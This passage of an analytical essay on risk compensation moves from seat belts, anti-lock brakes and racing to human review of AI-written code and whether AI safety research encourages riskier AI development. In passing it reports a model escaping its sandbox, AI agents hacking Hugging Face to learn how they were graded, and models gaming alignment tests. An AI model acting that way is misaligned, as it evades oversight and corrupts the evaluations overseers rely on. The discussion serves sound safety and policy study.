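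Reverse causation was another problem. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so a simple comparison can make seat belts appear to cause deaths. Cohen and Einav therefore used only the changes in belt use that the laws had produced. Belt use rose by about 22 percentage points under *primary* laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and by about 11 under *secondary* laws, which let them issue a fine only after stopping the driver for something else.

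Cohen and Einav found that seat belt use had no statistically significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. These deaths should have risen with belt use if belted drivers became careless. They reproduced some earlier findings of risk compensation, but these disappeared once they allowed for reverse causation.

Seat belts clearly saved car occupants' lives, though fewer than the government expected. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would prevent about 1,500 to 3,000 deaths a year, while the government estimated 5,536. If the government's forecast was right, riskier driving would have cancelled between 46% and 73% of the expected benefit. But more careless driving should also have killed more people outside cars, and there was no clear sign of that. The shortfall may instead be due to an engineering error that made the forecast too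 high, with no change in how people drove.

Nearly two decades later, *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) replicated this work and extended the data to 2019. By then, another 21 states had moved from a secondary law to a primary one. Primary laws reduced occupant deaths per mile driven by 5% to 9%, and the main estimates again showed no effect on deaths among people outside cars. But those deaths rose after states strengthened their laws in three of the four versions of the analysis that gave more weight to states with larger populations, so a small amount of risk compensation remains possible.

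A backfire, meaning a rise in total deaths, is much less plausible. In the period that Cohen and Einav studied, about 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 other people died on US roads each year. A 5% cut in occupant deaths would save 1,750 lives, so deaths among other people would have to rise by 35% to cancel the gain. With a 9% cut, they would have to rise by 63%. The occupant figures already include any deaths that occurred because belted drivers crashed more, so only the harm to other people still has to be subtracted.

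Death statistics cannot show how people drove. Researchers in Canada measured this directly when Newfoundland began to enforce a seat belt law and neighbouring Nova Scotia had none. They recorded speeds, distances between cars, and how drivers behaved at amber lights and when turning across oncoming traffic. Driving changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that people in Newfoundland drove more slowly on expressways, the opposite of what risk compensation predicts.

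### Taxis and racing cars

The evidence for a large offset is better among people who drive for a living. Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer while braking hard. They had done well in tests, and researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without them. Without random assignment, careful drivers might have chosen the safer cars. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes the trial, in which researchers recorded accidents from 1981 to 1983 and studied how the drivers behaved in 1985 and 1986.

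The taxis with anti-lock brakes crashed about as often as the others. The researchers identified six ways drivers gave up the advantage, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating what the brakes could do in some conditions. Taken at face value, the result means that changes in driving cancelled the brakes' entire safety benefit, but accident figures for part of one city's taxi fleet could easily hide a modest benefit. Taxi drivers, who drive all day, may also learn to use better brakes faster than ordinary motorists.

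Evidence from private cars points the same way but is less certain. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering found no significant effect of airbags or anti-lock brakes on collisions or injuries. Their study did not assign cars at random, and the lack of a significant effect does not rule out a real benefit. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that findings about seat belts apply to every safety device.

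Motor racing lets researchers hold more things constant. They are "essentially able to test how the same drivers, on the same tracks" respond to safer cars, the economist Russell Sobel told Insurance Journal in *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007). In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007), Sobel and Todd Nesbit found strong evidence that drivers in NASCAR, which runs the main American stock car races, became more reckless as their cars became safer.

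The response was modest, though. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), which quotes the paper, reports that a 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving over the seasons from 1972 to 1993. If this means that a driver's chance of injury in each accident falls by 10% and the number of accidents rises by 2%, injuries fall to 0.90 × 1.02 = 0.918 of their former level. That is a cut of 8.2% instead of 10%, so the extra accidents offset 18% of the safety benefit. Drivers had more accidents but no more injuries, although Insurance Journal called the result a backfire in its headline.

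When NASCAR made a head-and-neck restraint compulsory, it almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but the number of accidents per race went up. *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) found that the additional accidents increased the risk to spectators and pit crews. In Graham and Wiener's terms, the restraint transferred some of the risk from drivers to the people around them. Any estimate of whether it reduced harm overall has to count injuries to those people as well as to drivers.

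Formula One drivers seem to have offset much more of their safety gains by taking more risks. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* covers the seasons from 1963 to 1973 and estimates that safety changes, on average, left the number of driver casualties the same. Drivers responded more to changes in their chance of dying if an accident happened than to changes in overall safety. Estimates of the offset within motor racing alone therefore range from about a fifth to about 100%.

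### Do people aim for a fixed level of risk?

In 1982 the Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed a much stronger theory, *risk homeostasis*. He argued that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to restore it, much as a thermostat restores the temperature of a room. In Peltzman's theory drivers may keep some, all or none of the extra safety, depending on what they want, but in Wilde's they eventually offset all of it by taking more risks. If Wilde is right, a safety device cannot reduce accidents for long unless something else, such as a reward for safe driving, lowers the risk people are willing to accept.

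The researchers in Munich set out to test this theory, and their result fits it, but it also fits ordinary risk compensation, in which the offset can be large even if nobody has a fixed target level of risk. Telling the theories apart requires knowing whether the benefits of a safety measure last. In one of Anderson and colleagues' analyses, primary seat belt laws reduced occupant deaths by about 5% in the year they took effect and by about 9% after four or more years. The benefit should have shrunk if drivers had been returning to a target.

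Longer trends are also hard to reconcile with a fixed target level of risk. US road deaths per head fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012. According to LibreTexts, deaths per mile driven fell by about a third between 1994 and 2017, but should have fallen further because cars became so much safer. Some of that shortfall could reflect risk compensation, though LibreTexts suggests that drivers' phone use may also have contributed.

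Wilde's favourite example was Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Insurance claims fell by 40% for six weeks before returning to normal, and deaths took about two years to return to their earlier level. Wilde concluded that drivers took more care when the roads felt dangerous and relaxed once they had adapted. This is good evidence that people respond to danger they can perceive. But once the Swedes had learned to drive on the right, their roads were about as dangerous as before, so any theory would predict a return to the old accident rate.

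### When is the offset large?

People can respond only to protection that they notice or have heard about. In the 1960s, the US government required cars to have seat belts and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. Drivers feel the belt on every trip but may never know what the column does. Henderson says that when his young daughter asked to undo her belt to reach a book in the back of the car, he first slowed from at least 65 miles an hour to 55 and watched the road more closely. He could adjust because he knew exactly when the belt would be off, but he would have had no reason to slow down for a faulty steering column that he didn't know about.

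The offset also depends on what people gain by taking the risk. A racing driver who attempts a tighter pass may win the race, and a taxi driver who finishes a trip sooner can pick up another fare, but most motorists gain only a few minutes. This could explain why the largest estimates come from professionals and the smallest from the general public, although the studies also used different methods and examined different devices.

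Evidence on bicycle helmets shows that habit also matters. In one experiment, people who normally wore a helmet cycled more slowly without it, while others rode at the same speed either way. A helmet may therefore affect how fast regular users ride without making new users ride faster. Drivers may also respond to helmets. In an English study, they left slightly less room when they passed a cyclist with a helmet than when they passed the same cyclist without one, though researchers still dispute whether the difference affects safety.

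How people respond to protection also depends on who suffers if things go wrong. Adolph (2019) argues in *Misapplying moral hazard* that economists wrongly treat injuries like financial losses. Insurance may well encourage people to build on a flood plain, because an insurer can fully repay them for a flooded house. But nobody can fully compensate a driver for a severe disability, and a seat belt only reduces that danger. Adolph therefore expects rational drivers to take almost no extra risk when they wear seat belts. He cites research finding that belt laws also reduced fatal accidents among motorcyclists, who would have suffered if car drivers had become more careless.

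Evidence from HIV prevention supports his view. Circumcision lowers a man's risk of infection, and men know whether they are circumcised. Yet across 15 studies, circumcised men who have sex with men were no more likely than uncircumcised ones to skip condoms or have several partners. They would still have suffered the consequences of a mistake themselves.

Adolph goes too far if he means that people never trade physical safety for something else. Racing drivers evidently do, at the risk of their own lives. But his argument helps explain why the offset is often small when the protected person bears the remaining harm. It is less reassuring when other people bear that harm. A driver who goes faster because he is wearing a belt weighs the danger to himself, but may give too little weight to the danger to pedestrians, whom the belt does not protect.

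Someone who uses AI at work may have less reason to be careful than a motorist. For example, a programmer's software might display a green tick after an automated safety check. The programmer can see the protection, the employer rewards fast work, and customers will suffer most of the harm from any mistake. Based on the road evidence, we would expect a larger offset under these conditions, but the conditions alone do not establish that one occurs.

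### What happened when developers reviewed code written by AI

Software companies keep unusually detailed records of people checking the work of AI. Developers submit each proposed change to a program as a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reviews before the change goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one medium-sized company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer.

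Output per developer did roughly double by April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests were labelled as written by AI. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company relied increasingly on automated reviewers, which are also AI systems.

| Share of pull requests that received | From | To |
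|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People checked less as a new safeguard checked more, but this is risk compensation only if they checked less because of the safeguard. Reviewers may have relaxed because they knew that an automated reviewer would also look at the code. The same figures could also arise if, for example, reviewers had too little time or trusted the AI that wrote the code.

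In a partly automated car, for example, a driver who looks away from the road because the car steers well is overtrusting the car. One who looks away because a camera will sound an alarm if he is distracted for too long is responding to a safeguard. The two drivers need different remedies, because removing the alarm would make only the second one watch the road again.

The company's records fit a shortage of reviewers' time best. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled, as one would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful work and approved the rest with little scrutiny. Simple overtrust in AI-written code fits the records less well. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those labelled as AI-written were no less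 likely than others to receive a human review. They received about 9% more human comments after June 2025 and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion.

He and colleagues cannot isolate the response to automated review because it arrived for everyone at around the same time as the productivity target, and 82% of later pull requests received it. Company policy also accounted for some of the change. Towards the end of the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. An employer that removes a check to save time has responded to the safeguard, even if every reviewer is as careful as before.

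It is also unclear whether the code became less safe. Developers sometimes reverse a change that causes trouble, and the share of pull requests that did this fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would probably have revealed a sudden collapse in quality, but they can miss security flaws, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain over several years. Nobody can calculate an offset without knowing how many defects the automated reviewers should have caught.

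*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which almost all respondents had some experience of AI review, and 79% used AI to help them understand pull requests or guide their review. Its interviews suggest that developers turned to AI because they already had too much to review. A shortage of time could also explain these findings, although the survey's correlations cannot establish cause.

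In the same survey, 89% of respondents said that they checked whether comments from AI reviewers were valid. This check catches false alarms but not real problems that the reviewer overlooked, because it leaves no comment on those. To find them, a developer must read the code as carefully as if there had been no automated review, and a busy developer may be tempted to skip that work.

The same temptation weakens rules that require a person to approve what an AI system does. At He and colleagues' company, 68% of pull requests still had a human review at the end of the study, but only 21% had a review with a written comment. Some people may have read carefully and approved without commenting, so the 21% probably understates how much they checked. But under a rule that counts approvals, the figure would be 68% no matter how carefully people had read the code. If managers then gave the AI riskier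 work because a person had signed off on it, the oversight rule would have led them to take more risk.

### How to isolate the response to a safeguard

An experiment could test whether people check AI-written code less carefully because of a safeguard or because they trust the AI. Researchers would give every participant the same code, with the same hidden faults, and tell one randomly chosen group that an automated reviewer had already checked it. If that group found fewer faults than a group told nothing, the difference could not come from the quality of the AI or from a heavier workload. A third group could be told that the AI was highly capable but that nobody had checked its work, which would measure the effect of overtrust alone. To calculate how much of the automated reviewer's benefit is lost when people check less carefully, the researchers would also need to know how many of the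 faults the reviewer catches.

The experiment on image labels by Höltervennhoff and colleagues comes closer to this design than the studies of code review. The labels made false claims more believable when the claims appeared with human-made pictures. Trust in a capable AI cannot explain this effect. Participants seem to have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that a post was true. A developer who reads code less closely because an automated reviewer flagged no problems would be making the same mistake.

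## Could better safety research lead developers to build more dangerous AI?

In theory, it could. A developer that learns to make AI safer can build the same system at a lower risk, or use the new technique to build a more powerful system at a risk it is willing to accept. In a simple model, the added power can cancel the whole safety benefit of the research, and under some assumptions the research increases the overall risk. Leading developers make some training and releases conditional on their safeguards, so better safeguards do allow more powerful models. Nobody has measured how much of the safety benefit is lost this way.

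### A single developer

In a simple model, a single developer has no rivals. Outside researchers do an amount *S* of safety work, and the developer then chooses the capability *C* of the system it will build. *C* = 0 is the most capable system that carries no risk of catastrophe. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe, or *survival*, is exp(−*C*/*S*). Survival is 61% when *C* is half of *S* and 37% when *C* equals *S*. If *S* doubles, the developer can double *C* at the same risk.

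The developer's payoff is zero after a catastrophe and *C* + *k* otherwise. The constant *k* is the value it places on carrying on without any risky AI, compared with a catastrophe. Its expected payoff is therefore

exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

An extra unit of capability raises the payoff by a fraction of about 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the chance of survival by a fraction of about 1/*S*. Adding capability is worthwhile as long as *C* + *k* is smaller than *S*, so the best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if *S* is smaller than *k*. The table shows the results for *k* = 1, first with no limit on capability and then with a ceiling of 3. The probabilities of catastrophe are unrealistically high to keep the numbers simple.

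| Safety work (*S*) | Capability, no ceiling | Survival, no ceiling | Capability, ceiling of 3 | Survival, ceiling of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

Without a ceiling, more safety work always makes a catastrophe more likely. For example, when *S* rises from 2 to 4, survival would rise from 61% to 78%, a gain of 17 percentage points, if the developer kept capability at 1. Instead, the developer raises capability to 3, and survival falls 13 points from 61%. The added capability offsets about 178% of the potential gain, so the safety work clearly backfires.

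The developer is acting in its own interest, since its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89. Risky AI is hardly worth building when *S* is low, but safety work makes it worthwhile. Similarly, the earliest aircraft killed few passengers because the danger kept people from flying in them.

The result depends on *k*. If the developer thinks going without risky AI would be exactly as bad as a catastrophe, *k* is zero and the chance of survival stays at 37% regardless of how much safety work anyone does, because the developer takes enough extra risk to cancel the benefit. If it thinks going without would be even worse, *k* is negative and safety work helps. At *k* = −1, the chance of survival rises from 22% to 29% as *S* goes from 2 to 4. Such a developer takes very large risks from the start, so it has less reason to respond to better protection by taking more.

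The size of the offset also depends on the kind of safety research. The formula applies to research that makes each unit of capability less dangerous. If a fix instead raised survival by the same proportion at every level of capability, the developer would face the same trade-off as before and choose the same *C*, so none of the safety gain would be offset. Research that mainly protects people from systems already in use should therefore provoke less risk compensation than research that makes much stronger systems acceptable.

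Errors about safety can be worse than the compensation itself. If the developer believes *S* is 4 when it is actually 2, the developer chooses a capability of 3 and expects a 47% chance of survival, but the true chance is 22%.

### Why a ceiling on capability matters

With a capability ceiling of 3, survival falls until *S* reaches 4 and then recovers. Once the developer reaches the ceiling, it can't use additional safety to increase capability, so all of that safety goes towards survival. Between *S* = 2 and *S* = 10, survival rises by 13 points, compared with 30 at constant capability, so the increase in capability offsets 55% of the gain. The same research programme can therefore look harmful early on and beneficial later.

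A ceiling on capability might come from law, cost or the limits of current technology. It might also exist because more capability would bring little benefit. Airlines, for example, have little to gain from reducing their safety margin, because flying a modern airliner as recklessly as possible would save its passengers only a few minutes and perhaps a little money. If AI developers come to believe that a slightly more capable system would bring enormous wealth or scientific progress, they will be more like racing drivers, who have much to gain from a little extra speed.

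The ceiling also explains the main reply to the model, which is that risk compensation happens only if developers are limiting capability for safety's sake. Suppose a developer would build a system of capability 3 whatever the danger. The chance of survival is then 5% at *S* = 1, 22% at *S* = 2 and 47% at *S* = 4, so any additional safety work raises it.

This reply was more convincing before the summer of 2026. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model because internal tests had found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* added that Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own safety policy. The same day, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026)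 reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, the closed environment in which developers test a model. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) noted that by late September both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some training to improve safety.

These companies were showing some restraint that better safety techniques could lead them to relax, but the restraint was modest. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed a joint pause with rival companies and that agreement might be hard to reach. OpenAI had already launched GPT-6 Astra by then. A developer that delays a model for a few weeks is much closer to the limit of what it could release than one that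 shelves it for years, so it would have less room to take more risk in response to better safety techniques.

### What changes when developers compete

A developer with rivals may be less careful than it would like to be. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled a race in which each company buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A company's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case everyone suffers a loss.

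In their model, a company that spends an amount *x* of computing power on performance and *z* on safety achieves

- performance: *p* = *B* × *x*^*β*
- safety: *s* = *A* × *z*^*α* ÷ *p*^*θ*

*A* and *B* measure how productive the company is, while *α* and *β* measure how quickly safety and performance grow with computing power. *s* is the odds that the company avoids a disaster, so *s* = 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance. The exponent *θ* represents the *safety tax*, which is how much more it takes to deploy a system that respects human values than an equally capable one that does not. More powerful systems are much harder to make safe when *θ* is high, but better performance makes safety easier when *θ* is negative.

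Suppose that computing power becomes cheaper and every company uses four times as much for both purposes. With *α* and *β* both at 0.5, performance doubles. The additional safety spending would double the odds of avoiding disaster, but the higher performance divides them by 2^*θ*:

| Safety tax (*θ*) | Odds before | Odds after | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 to 1 | 5.7 to 1 | rises from 80% to 85% |
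| 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 | stays at 80% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | falls from 80% to 67% |

Jensen and colleagues found the same threshold when they also let companies change how they divide their computing power. Among identical companies, cheaper computing power reduces safety if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, and increases it if *θ* is smaller. A government that subsidised computing power in the hope that companies would spend it on safety could therefore reduce safety instead.

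Safety research could move companies across that line. If researchers found methods that kept working as systems grew stronger, *θ* might fall from 2 to 0.5, and cheaper computing power would then improve safety instead of reducing it. The single-developer model leaves out this benefit. Nobody knows which side of the line real developers are on because, as Jensen and colleagues acknowledge, there is far less research on how safety grows with computing power than on how performance does.

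Closer rivals can also be more dangerous, again depending on the safety tax. In one set of calculations, one company was twice as productive as the other, and a subsidy halved the price of computing power for one of them. When the safety tax was fairly high, subsidizing the weaker company narrowed the gap and encouraged both to cut corners, while subsidizing the leader relieved the pressure on it. At the highest safety taxes, giving no subsidy was best. When the tax was low and either company could cause a disaster, helping the weaker one was better, because a company that fell too far behind would neglect safety to catch up.

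Helping the more careful company does not reliably improve safety either. If one company greatly underestimates how hard safety is, and only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising its rival does more good. But if their beliefs differ only a little, the same subsidy can reduce safety. When the companies differ only in how much they fear a disaster, subsidising the bolder one is often better. The bolder company can then compete less hard, while the more fearful one will not sacrifice as much safety to keep up.

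In this model, a large enough subsidy to a single company makes a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because the other companies can no longer compete and the favoured one can spend its cheap computing power on safety. But this result assumes that performance matters only for winning. In the single-developer model, the developer has no rivals and still turns extra safety into extra capability, because it values capability for its own sake. Ending a race therefore removes one motive for taking risks, but the prospect of what a more powerful system could do may still be enough to lead a developer to take them.

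Jensen and colleagues tested these results by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of values, but did not prove them. Companies in the model cannot enter or leave the race, and they make their choices only once. The calculations are most useful for showing that a helpful-sounding intervention can become harmful when one unmeasured number changes.

### Does safety only postpone the failure?

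Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, make a different argument against safety measures. They ask the reader to imagine a climber who is certain to fall. At four feet above the ground she asks for chalk, which will improve her grip. If she gets it, she will climb higher before she falls and may die instead of breaking a few bones, so it would be wrong to give it to her. The philosophers argue that AI safety measures may be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

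1. A failure will happen, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt safety measures than if we do not.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

This argument holds even if developers don't change their behavior in response to safety measures. If AI grows more powerful every year regardless, a safeguard that delays the first disaster by five years makes that disaster worse. The offset from developers taking more risks would be zero, but the safeguard could still do net harm.

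The argument also does not apply to every precaution. Sterilising a scalpel does not make scalpels more dangerous over time, and locking a door does not make burglars stronger. Cappelen and colleagues present their conclusion as a puzzle and ask those who reject it to say which premise is false. They discuss three replies, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism.

Optimists deny that failure is certain. To support this, they have to argue that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Safety measures that only make disasters rarer are not enough, because a rarer disaster comes later, when AI is more powerful.

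A constant 1% yearly chance of disaster adds up to 63% over a century and 95% over three, so disaster is certain in the long run. But if the chance starts at 10% and halves every year, the probability that a disaster ever happens is only about 19%. Compared with a world in which disaster is certain, the disaster would then have to be more than five times as bad to cancel the benefit of the lower probability. The harm could grow that much. If it doubles each year while the chance halves, the expected harm hardly falls from one year to the next.

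Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep up with increasingly dangerous AI. They argue that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or equipment. Near-perfect safety requires precision, which makes it much harder to achieve than fairly good safety, whereas causing damage requires no precision. Even if AI helps to defend against AI and the two sides stay evenly matched on average, a brief lapse in defence does more damage as both grow stronger.

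These are good reasons to expect trouble, but they do not show that disaster is certain. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents gained access to the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. This 2026 incident shows that existing safeguards could fail, which gives optimists little support. However, it fell far below the philosophers' threshold of 10,000 deaths for a failure, so it is little evidence about whether such a failure is inevitable.

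Even if AI failures are inevitable, mitigation could limit the damage, as a net does for a falling climber. This is an objection to the second premise. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation can also fail and that nobody can undo a death. They add that mitigation may change when failures happen. Suppose the harm from a failure grows with the square of the years before it happens. A failure in year 10 would cause 100 units of harm, but an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 would cause 125 on average, although the expected date is the same.

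However, they concede that fixing handles to the rock could be a good idea. The climber will get higher, so a fall will begin higher up, but she can also grab a handle as she falls. Many AI safeguards are more like handles than chalk. For example, OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Such a switch may make the company more willing to continue training, but it may also cut short whatever goes wrong. Whether it reduces harm overall depends on how much more risk the company takes because of it.

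Holists say it is a mistake to focus on the first failure. In one example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times as deadly but still saves 2,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues treat holism as a challenge to the third premise, but this example counts against the second, since the world can be better off when the first failure is worse.

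One answer is that later AI disasters are not certain, and that a small disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one. The argument depends on how large that effect is. In the example of the village and the town, losing the village would save more lives on average than it took if it reduced the chance of the attack on the town by more than 7 percentage points. A defender of safety measures has to argue that the lessons of small disasters reduce the risk by less than this, or that people can learn them with less harm.

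There is some evidence that developers can respond to warnings without a mass-casualty disaster. OpenAI, for example, paused training after a model escaped its sandbox. Monitoring that reveals near misses can thus both warn developers and protect people. The argument that safety work removes useful warnings has more force against safeguards that hide minor faults without preventing serious ones.

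Other holists say the delay is worthwhile because a more serious first failure teaches more. Cappelen and colleagues object that the same reasoning applies to every later climb, and that institutions may learn too slowly to keep up with AI. Still others hold that the benefits of AI before a disaster could outweigh the harm from the disaster, but that would require confidence about both, which nobody has.

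The argument is valid, but its first and third premises are much less certain for AI than for the climber. The third fails if something else limits how powerful AI becomes, because delaying a failure no longer makes it worse once AI has reached that limit. The ceiling of 3 ended the backfire in the single-developer model in the same way. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on certain AI research and restrictions on hardware among the possible policy consequences. Their argument therefore supports limiting capability more strongly than it supports neglecting safety.

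### Research that makes models safer and more capable

Safety research can also increase capability directly, before any developer decides how to respond to it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls such gains *capabilities externalities*. Its example is training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. This can make the model more polite and less likely to help with a crime. But people also prefer clever and correct answers, so the same training can make the model better at summarising documents or writing code.

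Truthfulness raises the same problem. A model can become more truthful by learning more facts, which is a gain in capability. It can also become more honest about what it believes or better at judging how confident it should be. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to concentrate on these two improvements.

Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to report how a method affects both a safety measure and general ability. They compared how accurately various models classified images with how well the same models noticed unusual ones. More accurate models were generally better at noticing unusual images, so a researcher could raise this safety score simply by building a better model. Some methods raised it without a substantial gain in accuracy, and the two researchers count these as clear progress on safety.

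One proposal is to judge research by whether it improves the balance between safety and capability. In the single-developer model, survival depends only on the ratio of *C* to *S*. A technique that doubles *S* and raises capability by half therefore improves survival. If it doubles both, survival stays the same, and if it doubles *S* but triples capability, survival falls. In that last case the technique itself causes the harm, even if developers don't respond to the added safety by taking more risk.

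Training from human feedback could increase risk in two ways. It makes models more useful, and it makes them easier to control, which may persuade a company to release a stronger one. Researchers can avoid a capability gain by choosing another method, but they cannot control what a company does with a method that works. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention the worry that safety work will make AI seem safer than it is and lead companies to release it sooner. In 2022 they thought many companies did too little safety work for this to be an immediate problem, but they wanted researchers to be on guard against it later.

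Some researchers reply that they need powerful models to study the problems that powerful models will cause. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected safety problems can be studied without such models, and that others will advance capabilities anyway. The second point can also be used to defend those researchers, because if others would soon have made the same advance, a safety researcher who makes it first has added little risk.

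### What release decisions show

Safeguards are a formal condition for building and releasing some models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It wants this documentation to develop into *safety cases*, evidence-based arguments about risk like those the aviation and nuclear industries use, but calls that an aspiration. By November, OpenAI required one review before a model could move from research to staff use and another before public release.

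Suppose a company shelves a model because it fails a safety review. If researchers then learn how to fix the model's faults, the company can release it. In that sense, better safety research does lead to the release of more capable models. But the public would receive a corrected version of the model that failed. To calculate how much the added capability offsets the safety gain, one would have to know how much the correction reduced the risk and how much the added capability increased it. Neither amount can be inferred from the company's decision to shelve the model.

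A strict release rule can produce a full offset without making anyone less safe. Suppose the developer in the model may accept at most a 1% risk of catastrophe and always accepts that much. Each time *S* doubles, the developer doubles *C*, and the risk stays at 1%. All of the expected safety benefit disappears, much as in Wilde's theory that drivers aim for a fixed level of risk, but people get a more capable system with no added risk. The rule fails if the developer misjudges the risk. If it believes *S* is twice its true value, it will build a system with a risk of about 2% and report 1%.

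Outside reviewers have found it hard to check such judgements. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from *misaligned* models, which do not behave as their developer intends, as low. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

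METR's finding does not show that safety work had achieved little, or that Anthropic had not yet had to rely on it, because the models' limited capabilities have two possible explanations. Anthropic may have built the strongest systems it could, in which case safety work had nothing to offset. Or it may have held back because it did not trust its safeguards, in which case better safeguards could lead it to build stronger ones. The finding concerns how dangerous the models were in July 2026, whereas the offset depends on what Anthropic would have built with better or worse safeguards.

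An increase in risk over time doesn't by itself show that safety research backfired. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's summer 2025 models as "very low, but not fully negligible". A year later Anthropic rated the risk as low, one step worse, although its researchers had been working on safety throughout. This would be a backfire only if the safety work had made the models more capable. Competition, cheaper computing power and ordinary technical progress would have made them stronger anyway, and without the safety work the rating might have been even worse.

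Limited capability is also becoming a less reliable reason to call a model safe. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from those tasks alone. It still thought the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

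Safety is even harder to measure. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that a model may score well on an alignment test only because it learned in training to game the test. Researchers who studied seat belt laws could count deaths in dozens of states before and after each law. A similar study of AI would be harder because there are only a few leading developers, they change their models and safeguards at the same time, and the disaster in question has not happened.

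Before testing a new safeguard, a developer could record which model it would release without the safeguard and which it would release if the safeguard worked. Outside evaluators could then test the weaker model without the safeguard and the stronger model with it. The results would provide some evidence of whether the developer was using better protection to reduce risk or to release a more dangerous model, though they would not establish the chance of a catastrophe.

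## Can one safeguard used everywhere become a common point of failure?

A safeguard used everywhere can become a common point of failure. In July 2024, a faulty update to one company's security software crashed millions of computers within hours. This was not risk compensation, because it didn't require anyone to become careless. Sharing a safeguard can still be the better choice if the shared one is good enough, or if separate safeguards would have failed together anyway. Recent tests of AI models suggest that separate safeguards built on AI may often fail together.

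### Ten firms and one filter

Suppose ten firms each use their own filter to block attacks on their AI systems. Each filter misses 2% of attacks, and the misses are independent, so an attack that gets past one filter is no more likely to get past another. All ten firms then switch to the same filter, which misses only 1%. The table shows what happens when someone tries the same attack on every firm.

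| | Ten separate filters | One shared filter |
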